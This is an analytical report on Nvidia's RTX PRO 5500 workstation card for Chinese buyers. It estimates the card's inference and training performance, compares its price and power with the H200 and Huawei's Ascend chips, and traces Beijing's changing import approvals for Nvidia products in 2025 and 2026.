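The RTX PRO 5000, which Nvidia also sells outside China, appears to meet both limits without adjustment, with a TPP of 4,128 and a bandwidth of 1,344 GB per second. The RTX PRO 5500 has 17% more memory and 4% more bandwidth than the 72 GB version of the RTX PRO 5000, but uses twice the power. If Nvidia has capped the new card, its AI speed can be at most about 16% higher than the RTX PRO 5000's. An uncapped card would be more than 50% faster, which would make its price much easier to explain.

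## What the card can do for AI models

The RTX PRO 5500 has about 30% of an H200's speed and 60% of its memory, for about 42% of the price. That makes it a reasonable card for inference, especially with models that fit on one or two cards. It is less suited to training because it has no fast link to other cards, but Chinese companies have reportedly found that they can pre-train small models on cards like it.

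雷峰网's *喊出300万张订单，英伟达RTX PRO 5500为何遭到提前疯抢？*, a Chinese trade report of October 2026, noted that the card's real performance was still unproven. Until buyers test the card, the best estimates of its performance come from its specifications and measurements of similar hardware.

### Reading the prompt

A language model reads and writes text in pieces called tokens. It answers a request in two stages. First it processes the prompt, which is the question plus any documents or earlier messages sent with it. Then it writes the answer one token at a time.

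The whole prompt is available from the start, so the processor can apply each parameter it reads from memory to thousands of tokens at once. Memory speed therefore matters little at this stage, and computing speed sets the limit. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. For a model with 70 billion parameters and a prompt of 4,000 tokens (about 3,000 English words), that comes to:

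2 × 70 billion × 4,000 = 560 trillion operations

If Nvidia has capped the RTX PRO 5500 just under the export limit, a TPP of 4,800, the card can do at most 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second. It would then need at least 0.93 seconds to read this prompt. An uncapped card would need 0.6 to 0.7 seconds, and an H200 would need 0.28 seconds at the speed Nvidia lists. Real chips reach only part of their theoretical speed, so all these times are minimums.

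雷峰网's figures support the idea of a cap. Its sources put the AI speed of the RTX PRO 6000D, the earlier card for China, at 30% to 40% of the RTX PRO 6000's, and that of the RTX PRO 5500 at about twice the 6000D's. Since the RTX PRO 6000 has a TPP of 8,000, the 6000D would have 2,400 to 3,200 and the RTX PRO 5500 would have 4,800 to 6,400. The low ends of these ranges match the US limits for a chip of this size, which are 2,400 for a data-centre product and 4,800 for a workstation card. Nvidia may therefore have built the 6000D to stay within the data-centre limit, in which case the workstation label alone allowed it to double the new card's computing speed. The figures come partly from a server product manager whom 雷峰网 did not name, so this is only a plausible reading.

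A doubling would shorten the wait before an answer begins, but it would do little to speed up the answer once it starts. One server seller told 雷峰网 that the 6000D might perform much like the full RTX PRO 6000 in work that depends on memory. In other work, the seller said, software tuning could only partly make up for the 6000D's slower arithmetic.

### Writing the answer

Each new token of the answer depends on the one before it, so the processor has to read the parameters again for every token, and memory bandwidth sets the limit:

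Maximum tokens per second = bandwidth ÷ size of the parameters

With the 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, a single conversation can run at no more than about 20 tokens per second on the RTX PRO 5500 (1,398 ÷ 70) and about 69 on the H200 (4,800 ÷ 70).

Twenty tokens per second is faster than most people read, so it would be fast enough for an ordinary chatbot, but it is slow for models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer. If a model produced 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the user would wait more than eight minutes on an RTX PRO 5500 and about two and a half minutes on an H200.

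Operators can double the limit to 40 tokens per second by storing the parameters at 4 bits, which halves their size but usually reduces quality somewhat. They can also raise it with speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks all the guesses in one reading of its parameters.

Calculations like these are simplified, but more detailed ones can come close to real speeds. *RAPID-LLM* (2025) describes a program that predicts how long models take to run on a given system. Across 28 test cases on Nvidia's H100, its predictions differed from published measurements by 5.4% on average.

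### Serving many users at once

At 20 tokens per second, most of the card's arithmetic units would sit idle. Operators use more of them by batching, which means using each reading of the parameters for many conversations. Running fifty short conversations at once would slow each one only slightly, to about 18 tokens per second, and raise total output to almost 900 tokens a second.

On paper, this works until the batch reaches about 215 conversations, when arithmetic on a capped card takes as long as reading the memory. In practice the card usually runs out of memory first. To avoid recalculating the whole conversation for every new token, the model stores intermediate results for each earlier token, in what engineers call the key-value cache, or KV cache. Its size depends on the model's design. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, and in each layer it stores 8 keys and 8 values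 per token, each consisting of 128 numbers. At two bytes a number, each token takes:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = about 0.33 MB

A conversation of 8,000 tokens therefore needs 2.6 GB. The parameters take up 70 GB of an RTX PRO 5500's memory, leaving only 14 GB, enough for five such conversations. The processor also has to read the cache for every token it generates, which slows the card further as conversations grow.

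The table shows the limits for conversations of this length, assuming that the software needs no other memory and, for the pair of cards, that the link between them adds no delay.

| Hardware | Parameters stored at | Conversations that fit | Maximum total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX PRO 5500 | 8 bits | 5 | 84 tokens/s |
| One RTX PRO 5500 | 4 bits | 18 | 306 tokens/s |
| Two RTX PRO 5500s | 8 bits | 37 | 619 tokens/s |
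| One H200 | 8 bits | 27 | 920 tokens/s |

A single RTX PRO 5500 can hold the 8-bit model but serves it poorly. The H200 has 3.4 times the bandwidth but produces 11 times the output, because it also has five times as much memory left for conversations. Two RTX PRO 5500s produce two thirds of the H200's output and, at the reported prices, cost $22,800, compared with $27,000 for the H200.

凤凰网's *2300多亿抢工作站显卡，大厂等它来救急* (2026) argued that Nvidia gave up bandwidth for memory capacity to suit inference. The point about capacity holds, because extra gigabytes can be worth more than extra bandwidth to an operator with many users. The article also said that inference depends entirely on memory, but reading prompts depends on arithmetic.

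### Models that need several cards

Many of the largest Chinese models use a design called mixture of experts. Part of each layer consists of many separate sub-networks, called experts. For each token, the model selects only a few experts, so even a model with a very large number of parameters uses only a small share of them.

MiniMax M2.7, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), has 230 billion parameters and uses about 10 billion per token. All 230 billion have to be in memory because the model may use any of them for the next token. At 8 bits per parameter, they fill 230 GB, which requires three RTX PRO 5500s or two H200s. Three RTX PRO 5500s would leave only 22 GB for conversations, and software divides work more easily among two, four or eight cards, so four is more practical. At 4 bits, the model takes up 115 GB and fits on two RTX PRO 5500s.

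The mixture-of-experts design suits the RTX PRO 5500 better than the older design, in which every token uses every parameter. MiniMax M2.7 needs a lot of memory, but for a single user the processor reads only about 10 GB per token at 8 bits per parameter. Even one card's bandwidth would allow 140 tokens per second. The advantage shrinks with more users, because their tokens use different experts and the processors have to read most of the model.

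Bigger models are harder to run on the card. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about one trillion parameters. At 8 bits each, they would leave only 8 GB free across 12 RTX PRO 5500s, so an operator would probably use 16 cards, in two machines of eight. Eight H200s have 1,128 GB in total, so the model fits in a single server in which NVLink connects all the chips.

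A test in April 2026 showed the benefit of keeping a model on a single card. A user of the social network X ran MiniMax M2.7 on several sets of Nvidia hardware. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s 96GB RTX PRO 6000 Matches Four RTX 5090s* (2026), one RTX PRO 6000 was as fast as four RTX 5090s and drew a quarter of the power. The four gaming cards had four times the total bandwidth, but this did not make them faster. This was one person's test, and the result may partly reflect the software settings.

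The result does not apply directly to the RTX PRO 5500. To fit 230 billion parameters into the RTX PRO 6000's 96 GB, the tester must have compressed them to 3.3 bits each or less. The 5500's 84 GB allows at most 2.9 bits each, even with no memory set aside for conversations, and quality tends to fall quickly at that level of compression.

### What is lost over PCIe

The usual way to spread a model over several cards is tensor parallelism. Each card holds a slice of every layer and calculates part of that layer's result, and the cards combine their parts before starting the next layer. The alternative, pipeline parallelism, gives each card a group of whole layers and passes the work from card to card. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026), which tested pairs of gaming cards including the RTX 5090, chose tensor parallelism because pipeline parallelism requires every new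 token to pass through the cards in turn.

With tensor parallelism, the cards spend time exchanging data. Llama 3 70B represents each token as 8,192 numbers, and the cards typically combine their results twice in each of its 80 layers. At two bytes a number, that is about 2.6 MB per token. The RTX PRO 5500's PCIe connection can send 64 GB per second in each direction, so the transfer itself takes almost no time while the model is generating text. Most of the added time comes from the short delay in starting each of the 160 exchanges. If each delay lasted 20 microseconds, they would add about 3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise takes 25 milliseconds on two cards.

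Reading a prompt is different because the cards process thousands of tokens together. For the 4,000-token prompt, each of two cards has to send about 10.5 GB, which takes 0.16 seconds over PCIe, plus 0.47 seconds for the arithmetic. With eight cards, the arithmetic takes only 0.12 seconds, but each card has to send about 18 GB, which takes 0.29 seconds. The cards would spend more time communicating than calculating, and eight would finish only about one and a half times as fast as two. Over NVLink, which is seven times as fast as PCIe, the eight-card exchange would take 0.04 seconds. These simplified estimates ignore the fact that good software does some of the communication during the arithmetic.

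Measurements of linked machines also show substantial losses. In *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters*, Bhimani, Escobar and colleagues (2026) connected two of Nvidia's small DGX Spark computers by a network cable that carries 25 GB per second each way. They ran 17 open-weight models with 8 billion to 235 billion parameters, serving up to 64 requests at a time. The pair's peak output was typically 1.59 times that of one machine with tensor parallelism and 1.39 times with pipeline parallelism. A single machine also used less GPU energy per token than the pair when serving the same number of requests. Both the link and the processors are slower than the RTX PRO 5500's, so these ratios are only a rough guide.

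Splitting a model across several chips is inefficient even with NVLink. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) tested servers with Nvidia's B200 and B300 data-centre chips. Spreading an 8-billion-parameter model over eight chips raised output by only 12% to 30%, and a 70-billion-parameter model reached 2.5 times the output of one chip. With the larger model, one B200 produced about 4,100 tokens per second and eight together produced about 11,000. Eight separate copies could in theory have produced almost 33,000. The paper recommends separate copies for small models when total output matters more than the speed of each answer.

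ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent could follow the same advice with most of their cards by dividing them into thousands of small groups, each running its own copy of the model and exchanging no data with the others. It makes sense for each group to have just enough cards to hold the model and a good number of conversations. In the 70-billion-parameter example, the second card would still be well worth adding if the link between the cards reduced output by a fifth, because it makes room for seven times as many users.

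For mixture-of-experts models, operators can also place whole experts on different cards and send each token to the cards that hold the experts it needs. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used this method on a server with eight H100s. The method requires frequent exchanges among all the cards, so a slow connection limits how widely an operator can spread the experts.

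### Why training is harder

Training requires more memory per parameter than inference. In a common set-up, the cards store each parameter in two forms, along with its gradient (the direction in which to adjust it) and two running averages that steady the adjustments. This takes about 16 bytes per parameter. A card's 84 GB can hold 70 billion parameters for inference at 8 bits, but only about 5 billion for training, before counting the intermediate results. Training a 70-billion-parameter model therefore requires at least 14 cards.

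It also requires far more arithmetic. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, that is:

6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²² operations

Training mostly uses 16-bit numbers, and a capped RTX PRO 5500 can do up to 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If each card achieved 40% of that, training would take 320 cards about 25 days.

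The cards would also have to communicate. In the simplest arrangement, each card processes a different part of the training text. After every step, all the cards combine their gradients, so that they make the same adjustments. The time this takes over PCIe, relative to the time spent on arithmetic, is roughly:

Communication ÷ arithmetic = 1,250 ÷ tokens per card in each step

A larger model increases computation and communication in the same proportion, so the relative slowdown from communication depends on how many tokens each card processes per training step. Steps that are too large waste computation, and a typical step has four million tokens. Dividing those among 320 cards gives each card 12,500 tokens, and communication then adds 10% to the time.

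Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take 75 times as much arithmetic, and 320 cards would need more than five years. With 10,000 cards, the calculations alone would take two months. But each card would have only 400 tokens per step and would spend three times as long communicating as calculating, so the training would take eight months.

Engineers can reduce the time lost to communication by using larger steps, overlapping communication with arithmetic, or splitting the model in other ways. But the estimate assumes that every card can always use its full PCIe speed, and connections between machines are often slower. Data-centre chips also depend on such connections once a job outgrows one group of NVLink-connected chips. However, a job needs fewer H200s because each does 3.3 times as much work as a capped RTX PRO 5500, and NVLink handles the heaviest exchanges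 inside the server. The RTX PRO 5500 is therefore a reasonable training card for small models but becomes more wasteful as models grow.

### The reported pre-training tests

On 2 December 2026, Liu reported in The Information (*Nvidia’s Desktop Chips Become China’s Fallback for AI Training*) that ByteDance and other Chinese companies had recently discovered they could train models by connecting large numbers of Nvidia's desktop chips. Liu cites three people with direct knowledge of the matter. 정, summarising the report in Korean, adds that these were early tests with linked RTX PRO 5500s and that the cards proved usable for pre-training small models.

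Public accounts of the tests do not give the number of cards, the size of the models, the training time or the network design, so outsiders can't tell how much performance was lost to communication between cards. The claim is believable because calculations suggest that a few hundred cards could train a small model, but it doesn't show that the companies could train their largest models this way.

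Some of the companies' tests may have used related cards, such as the RTX PRO 6000 or 6000D, instead of the RTX PRO 5500. The first samples of the 5500 were due only in December, or in November according to 雷峰网's sources, so connecting large numbers of them by 2 December would have been difficult. Liu's opening also refers only to chips made for desktop computers. Tests on the related cards would still be informative, because those cards also rely on PCIe.

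Some buyers are planning clusters of the new card anyway. Weimob, a Chinese company that provides online shops and marketing services, intends to buy about 5,000 RTX PRO 5500s and rent out any spare capacity, according to The News International's *China's Weimob turns to Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 for AI GPU cluster* (2026). At $11,400 each, the cards would cost $57 million, though a buyer this size may well pay more than ByteDance. Together, the cards would draw up to 3 megawatts.

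### Price and power compared with the H200

The comparison uses the prices Reuters reported for Chinese buyers and assumes Nvidia has capped the RTX PRO 5500 at a TPP of 4,800. It leaves out servers and networks.

| | RTX PRO 5500 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per GB of memory | $136 | $191 |
| Price per GB/s of bandwidth | $8.15 | $5.63 |
| Price per unit of TPP | $2.38 | $1.71 |
| Maximum power per GB/s of bandwidth | 0.43 W | 0.15 W |

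The RTX PRO 5500 costs 29% less than the H200 per gigabyte of memory, so it is a cheaper way to hold a large model. It costs 45% more per unit of bandwidth and 39% more per unit of computing speed, which makes running a model fast more expensive. A company with free access to both would probably choose the H200 for most work, so the size of the Chinese orders reflects what the buyers can obtain more than the card's value for money.

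The RTX PRO 5500's price looks better when compared with those of other Nvidia cards on sale in China. 雷峰网 reported that large buyers had been quoted about 85,000 yuan, or roughly 1,000 yuan per gigabyte of memory. Chinese dealers charged 180,000 to 190,000 yuan for the server version of the RTX PRO 6000, almost twice as much per gigabyte. The RTX 5090 cost about 57,000 yuan, or 1,800 yuan per gigabyte. Only the slower RTX PRO 6000D, at around 70,000 yuan, was cheaper per gigabyte. Prices had also risen outside China. Wccftech put the RTX PRO 6000 at up to $13,250, which was far above its launch price and, per gigabyte, close to the price of the RTX PRO 5500.

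Power is the card's weakest point. Three million cards at 600 watts each would draw:

3,000,000 × 600 W = 1.8 gigawatts

The three million cards would need 1.8 gigawatts, nearly the output of two large nuclear reactors, excluding cooling and the rest of each server. About 870,000 H200s would provide the same total bandwidth with 0.6 gigawatts. At the reported price, they would cost $23.6 billion, compared with $34.2 billion for the RTX PRO 5500s, but they would have only about half as much memory. If Nvidia delivered 5% to 10% of the three million cards, those delivered would need 90 to 180 megawatts.

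Actual power draw may be lower, since 600 watts is a maximum. Nvidia sells a version of the RTX PRO 6000 that is limited to 300 watts. Operators could probably lower the RTX PRO 5500's power limit too without slowing answer generation much, because its processor spends much of that stage waiting for data from memory.

An RTX PRO 5500 running at full power all year uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours of electricity. At an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $420, less than 4% of the card's purchase price. For a buyer of hundreds of thousands of cards, finding buildings with enough power and cooling is harder than paying for the electricity.

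## How Beijing moved from blocking Nvidia cards to approving this one

Chinese companies need their own government's consent to buy chips, even those that comply with US rules. From September 2025, Beijing blocked or restricted several Nvidia products that Washington allowed. In late September 2026, it signalled that it would let companies buy the RTX PRO 5500, which has the same memory capacity and bandwidth as a card it had rejected a year earlier.

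### Who has to agree

The reports mention three Chinese bodies. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has told companies which Nvidia products to stop buying. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees the chip industry, asks companies for their purchase plans and tells them what it is prepared to approve. The customs agency controls what enters the mainland. Hong Kong is outside the mainland's customs border, so a company can own chips there without importing them into the mainland.

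Unlike BIS, Beijing has published no technical thresholds for these products. Outsiders usually learn of its decisions from unnamed people at the companies, and have to infer the policy from what the authorities allow.

Chinese officials can also allow a company to order the chips and later refuse the import, or allow the chips in for only one purpose.

### The RTX PRO 6000D, September 2025

Nvidia was already under pressure in China by August 2025. Fortune reported that officials were asking whether a company that obeyed US export controls was discriminating against Chinese customers, and that Beijing had often used antitrust measures to retaliate against such controls.

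In the week of 17 September, the Cyberspace Administration told companies including Alibaba to stop testing the RTX PRO 6000D and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). The Financial Times, which had reported the instruction earlier, initially said it covered "all" Nvidia AI chips but then removed the word "all", according to a correction to Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). The instruction, as reported, therefore covered only the RTX PRO 6000D.

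Accounts differ on how much the companies wanted the card. The Financial Times reported that several had planned to order tens of thousands and had begun testing it with Nvidia's server suppliers. A year later, Reuters's sources said that Chinese companies had shown little interest. According to Stan, the companies hoped Washington would allow more powerful chips. *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (권, 2026) reports that they also thought the card too expensive for its performance.

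Both accounts can be true. Tens of thousands of cards is a small purchase for companies that had asked for a million H20s earlier the same year. The ban probably did them little harm at the time, so it is weak evidence that Beijing would deny them chips they badly needed. The ban mattered more as computing power became scarce. Nvidia has since discontinued the RTX PRO 6000D, and 권 reports that its price in China has doubled.

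By spring 2026 Beijing had broadened its instructions and was telling the largest AI companies to stop buying Nvidia processors, including the H20 and the RTX PRO 6000D, according to The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA’s RTX 5090D V2 imports*. It justified this by saying that chips from the Chinese makers Huawei and Cambricon now matched those products at the relevant work.

### The H200, January to May 2026

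The H200 was a harder decision for Beijing, because it is far more capable than the RTX PRO 6000D and Chinese companies wanted it. They had reportedly ordered about two million by January 2026, after President Trump agreed to allow sales to approved customers. Chinese customs blocked the chip that month, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*, and some of its parts suppliers paused production.

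Within weeks, Beijing appeared to change its mind. On 23 January, Advisor Perspectives' *China Tells Alibaba, Tech Firms to Ready Nvidia H200 Orders* (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that officials had told the largest technology companies to prepare H200 orders. Five days later, Reuters reported the first approvals. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent could buy more than 400,000 H200s in total, and other companies were waiting for later approvals, according to TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026).

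The approvals had limits. The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance Alibaba and Tencent* reports that officials had told companies in earlier meetings to buy foreign chips only when necessary. The authorities had also discussed requiring buyers to purchase Chinese chips in a set ratio to H200s, though it is unclear whether they adopted the idea.

By May, the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, according to The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*, but reportedly none had shipped. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said Beijing was holding back the purchases because it was "trying to keep their investment focused on their own domestic industry". Trump also said publicly that China was blocking the chip.

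Both men had an interest in blaming Beijing. News of the US clearances came out only in May, so Washington may have caused some of the earlier delay. But most of the chips stayed out of mainland China long after the companies had US permission, which supports Lutnick's account.

### The RTX 5090D V2, May 2026

Nvidia introduced the RTX 5090D V2, a gaming card made only for China, in August 2025 to comply with the US controls. The company marketed it to gamers and 3D animators, but Chinese AI companies also installed it in racks for training and inference because they could not get data-centre chips.

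On 15 May 2026 China stopped granting import permits for the card, according to a Financial Times report that The Next Web summarised. Jensen Huang was in Beijing that week with Trump's delegation. Customs had issued no formal notice when the story appeared, and Beijing had not said whether its reason was national security, competition law or a preference for Chinese chips.

AI companies were using a gaming card to get around Beijing's restrictions on buying Nvidia processors, and Beijing closed that route by stopping the permits. This is a more ordinary explanation for the decision than a message to Washington or Nvidia, although the timing makes it look like one.

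### A small opening for the H200

Two months later, very little had changed. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional committee on 14 July that "very few" H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

That month The Information described a more selective policy. Officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips across all companies, about a tenth of what buyers had reportedly ordered in January. Beijing wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference.

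The first sizeable deliveries followed in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s. Chinese authorities were granting import licences case by case, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Goel (2026) wrote that the licences were meant to help China's leading AI companies compete with American rivals. The Standard reported that Beijing wanted the companies to keep the rest of their H200s outside the mainland to support domestic chipmakers, but allowed them to install the chips in Hong Kong. Engineers on the mainland can use computers in Hong Kong over a network, so a company can gain computing power without importing the chips to the mainland.

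ByteDance and Tencent had each received 10,000 chips, or 10% to 13% of what their US licences allowed them to buy. The range reflects conflicting reports of the limit. The Financial Times put it at 100,000 chips per company, while earlier reports put it at 75,000, and The Next Web found no record of the limit changing.

By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval of large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report that AsiaOne published as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, and small quantities had entered through intermediaries. The permission to use H200s in Hong Kong had evidently not been enough to clear the stock.

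Prior (2026), in *$5.4 Billion In Nvidia (NASDAQ*, valued the chips at $5.4 billion, or $9,000 each. That looks far too low, since Reuters reported a price of $27,000 for Chinese buyers, which would make the chips worth $16.2 billion.

### The signal on the RTX PRO 5500

In late September 2026, The Information reported that the industry ministry had asked ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies how many RTX PRO 5500 cards they intended to buy and what they would use them for. The ministry told some of them that it planned to approve the purchases, according to 凤凰网.

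ByteDance was considering about one million cards, five times the upper limit reported in July for H200 approvals across all companies. An H200 is much faster, but ByteDance's cards would still have had about 45% more total memory bandwidth than 200,000 H200s.

Neither the ministry nor customs appears to have published a formal approval, and there are no reliable reports of conditions on quantity, use or location. When 凤凰网 wrote on 21 October that the orders complied with Chinese rules, it was still relying on the ministry's September message. The January approvals for the H200 were firmer than that message, yet no H200 chips had arrived four months later.

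The buyers have nevertheless acted as if they expect Beijing to agree. Besides the three large companies, Shenzhen-listed Tansun Technology disclosed on 13 October that it would buy 20,000 RTX PRO 5500s, which would cost $228 million at $11,400 each. The company warned investors that a supply shortage or foreign technology restrictions could delay or reduce the delivery. 권's summary of the disclosure does not list a refusal by the Chinese government among the risks.

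Nvidia does not plan commercial shipments before the first quarter of 2027, so customs has not yet had a large delivery to admit or refuse. The H200's history suggests that the customs decision will be a better test of Beijing's position than the ministry's message was.

### Why Beijing may have changed its position

Beijing may have approved the RTX PRO 5500 because the card is too weak to threaten Chinese chipmakers. This would explain why Beijing has been more open to it than to the H200, but it conflicts with the decisions to block the RTX PRO 6000D and the RTX 5090D V2, which are also weaker than the H200. Beijing reportedly justified its instructions on the 6000D and the H20 by saying that Chinese chips were already as good. If so, a modest Nvidia card competes with Chinese products more directly than the H200, which Reuters says has capabilities that Chinese chips have yet to match.

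The cards' intended use weakens this explanation further. In July Beijing wanted companies to reserve foreign chips for training and to prefer Chinese ones for inference. The companies want the RTX PRO 5500 mainly for inference, the market the July policy was meant to protect. Nvidia's limited production would reduce the harm to Chinese chipmakers, but it is unclear whether the ministry knew of the shortage in September.

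Another possibility is that Beijing approved the card as part of bargaining with Washington. The Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網, which reported ByteDance's interest in the card, asked in its headline whether the news was progress from a meeting between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. Other decisions also coincided with visits. Beijing approved H200 purchases in January while Huang was in China, and it stopped permits for the RTX 5090D V2 in May during Trump's state visit.

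These coincidences do not suggest a consistent strategy, because Beijing loosened its policy during one visit and tightened it during the other. If Beijing rejected the RTX PRO 6000D to get better chips, it succeeded when Trump allowed the H200, but it then kept most H200s out. Approving the RTX PRO 5500 is also a poor concession to the United States, since Nvidia expects to sell every card it can make. Beijing may still have timed its September message with the leaders' relationship in mind, but the timing is the only evidence for this.

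A shortage of computing power explains the change better. Two of Reuters's sources said Chinese companies' hopes of getting more powerful chips had faded as the US restrictions remained and computing capacity stayed scarce. Prices support their account. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which US rules keep out of China, cost more than 20 million yuan.

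The comparison with the RTX PRO 6000D also supports this explanation. The two cards have the same memory capacity and bandwidth, so Beijing's decisions in 2025 and 2026 probably differed more because of conditions in China than because of the product. The newer card may calculate up to twice as fast, but a faster card should have worried Chinese chipmakers more.

The chip shortage does not explain why Beijing held back 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, because a government concerned only with the shortage would have admitted those chips first. Together they have about as much memory bandwidth as two million RTX PRO 5500s, which is roughly 7 to 13 times the number of cards the three companies would receive if Nvidia filled 5% to 10% of their orders.

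Beijing therefore seems to be balancing the shortage against its wish to build up domestic chipmakers, as Reuters wrote of the January approvals. It may see less danger in a workstation card than in the H200, which would tie Chinese companies' most advanced training to American hardware and software. That would fit the small H200 quotas, although officials have not given this reason. Because the ministry asks about quantities and uses, it could also ration the RTX PRO 5500, as it has rationed the H200, if Chinese chipmakers began to lose orders.

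## The other sources of computing power open to the three companies

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent can also buy Chinese-made chips, rent Nvidia data-centre chips abroad or import licensed H200s. The best of these chips are much faster than the RTX PRO 5500 workstation card, but all of them were hard to get in large quantities in late 2026.

### What Chinese chips offer, and at what price

Huawei is the largest Chinese supplier. Its most advanced AI chip, the Ascend 950DT, has 144 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 4,000 GB per second, according to 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价，部分产品两个月内涨幅达到20%至50%*. That is 1.7 times the memory and 2.9 times the bandwidth of the RTX PRO 5500. Huawei designed the chip to train models and write answers.

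In September 2026 Huawei was quoting customers more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for each 950DT card, 20% to 50% above its quotes of two months earlier, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). The table compares the 950DT with a pair of RTX PRO 5500s and an H200, all running a 70-billion-parameter model at 8-bit precision with conversations of 8,000 tokens each.

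| | Two RTX PRO 5500s | One Ascend 950DT | One H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $22,800 | $37,255 | $27,000 |
| Memory | 168 GB | 144 GB | 141 GB |
| Conversations that fit | 37 | 28 | 27 |
| Maximum total output | 619 tokens/s | 781 tokens/s | 920 tokens/s |
| Output per $1,000 | 27 tokens/s | 21 tokens/s | 34 tokens/s |

On these figures, Nvidia's workstation card generates text more cheaply than Huawei's best chip. The numbers are theoretical limits that ignore the delay between the two Nvidia cards, and the 950DT's limit assumes that Huawei's software uses the memory as efficiently as Nvidia's does. A large buyer might also negotiate the quoted price down.

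Huawei's cheaper chip, the Ascend 950PR, processes users' requests before the model starts to answer. Its price rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000 in September, close to the 85,000 yuan that large buyers were reportedly quoted for an RTX PRO 5500. The price of the previous-generation Ascend 910C rose from about 90,000 yuan to more than 110,000, making it more expensive than Nvidia's new card.

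Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, has a chip tentatively called the 690. The broker Guohai Securities, cited by 观察者网, lists it with 196 GB of memory and more than 700 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If that is a dense speed, the chip's TPP is at least 11,200, more than twice the limit for a workstation card. Guohai wrote that mass production began in early 2026, but Reuters reported in September that Cambricon had not formally launched the chip and that the older 590 was still its flagship. Reuters's sources said the 690's price had risen 20% to 30% in two months, but did not say what the price was. Cambricon told a Chinese newspaper that it had not announced any price rise.

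Less information is available about T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit. The Next Web reported that an executive described its Zhenwu M890 as being in "scaled mass production", but this is the seller's own description and doesn't include a quantity.

Buyers of Chinese chips also have to adapt their software, because most AI programs are written for Nvidia hardware and moving them to Ascend takes rewriting and testing. According to 虎嗅网's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), the AI developer DeepSeek released software components in late September that let programmers use the same commands on both kinds of chip. These components reduce the work, but engineers still have to tune each model and check that it runs reliably. The RTX PRO 5500 avoids most of this work because it runs Nvidia's own software.

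### Why there are not enough Chinese chips

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, told reporters in September 2026 that production of Ascend chips was still far from meeting domestic demand. Huawei therefore had no plan to expand fully abroad and had supplied only very small quantities to a few countries, according to a transcript from the Chinese news outlet 界面新闻. Xu said that Huawei was selling as many chips as it could make and urged its suppliers to produce more, and faster.

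At the same session, Xu said that Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia's share of the Chinese market. Xu based this on the sales Huawei could count, but did not give a percentage or a method. The claim is plausible because Nvidia has sold few data-centre chips in China since the H20, and a company can lead that market while leaving most demand unmet.

Total Chinese output for 2026 is hard to establish, but figures from Huawei give a sense of scale. The company said in September that it had deployed more than 1,000 large systems built from the 910C. It was also installing and testing a cluster of 256,000 Ascend cards. If Nvidia filled 5% to 10% of the three companies' orders, they would receive a total of 150,000 to 300,000 RTX PRO 5500s, about as many cards as Huawei is using in that one cluster.

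ByteDance's biggest domestic chip suppliers are, in order, Huawei, Cambricon and the smaller Iluvatar CoreX. In June, Reuters reported that Iluvatar expected to deliver at least 50,000 chips to ByteDance in 2026, mainly for inference, to support the growth of Doubao. By September the figure was 100,000, and Iluvatar had given up chips meant for its own use to help reach it.

Manufacturing is the first obstacle. Chipmakers print circuits with light, and the finest patterns are easiest to make with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. Huawei executive Richard Yu acknowledged on 29 September that Chinese factories still rely on older machines that use deep ultraviolet light. Chinese EUV equipment remains in development. Yu also said that China's advanced factories could not keep up with demand. Huawei's phones and AI chips need the same kind of manufacturing capacity, so making more of one can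 leave less capacity for the other.

Foreign factories offer Chinese chip designers little help. US rules restrict the designers' use of TSMC and Samsung. In November 2026, Reuters reported that TSMC had suspended some of their advanced orders and was steering these customers towards 28- and 40-nanometre processes, which are far too old for a competitive AI chip. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has had trouble expanding.

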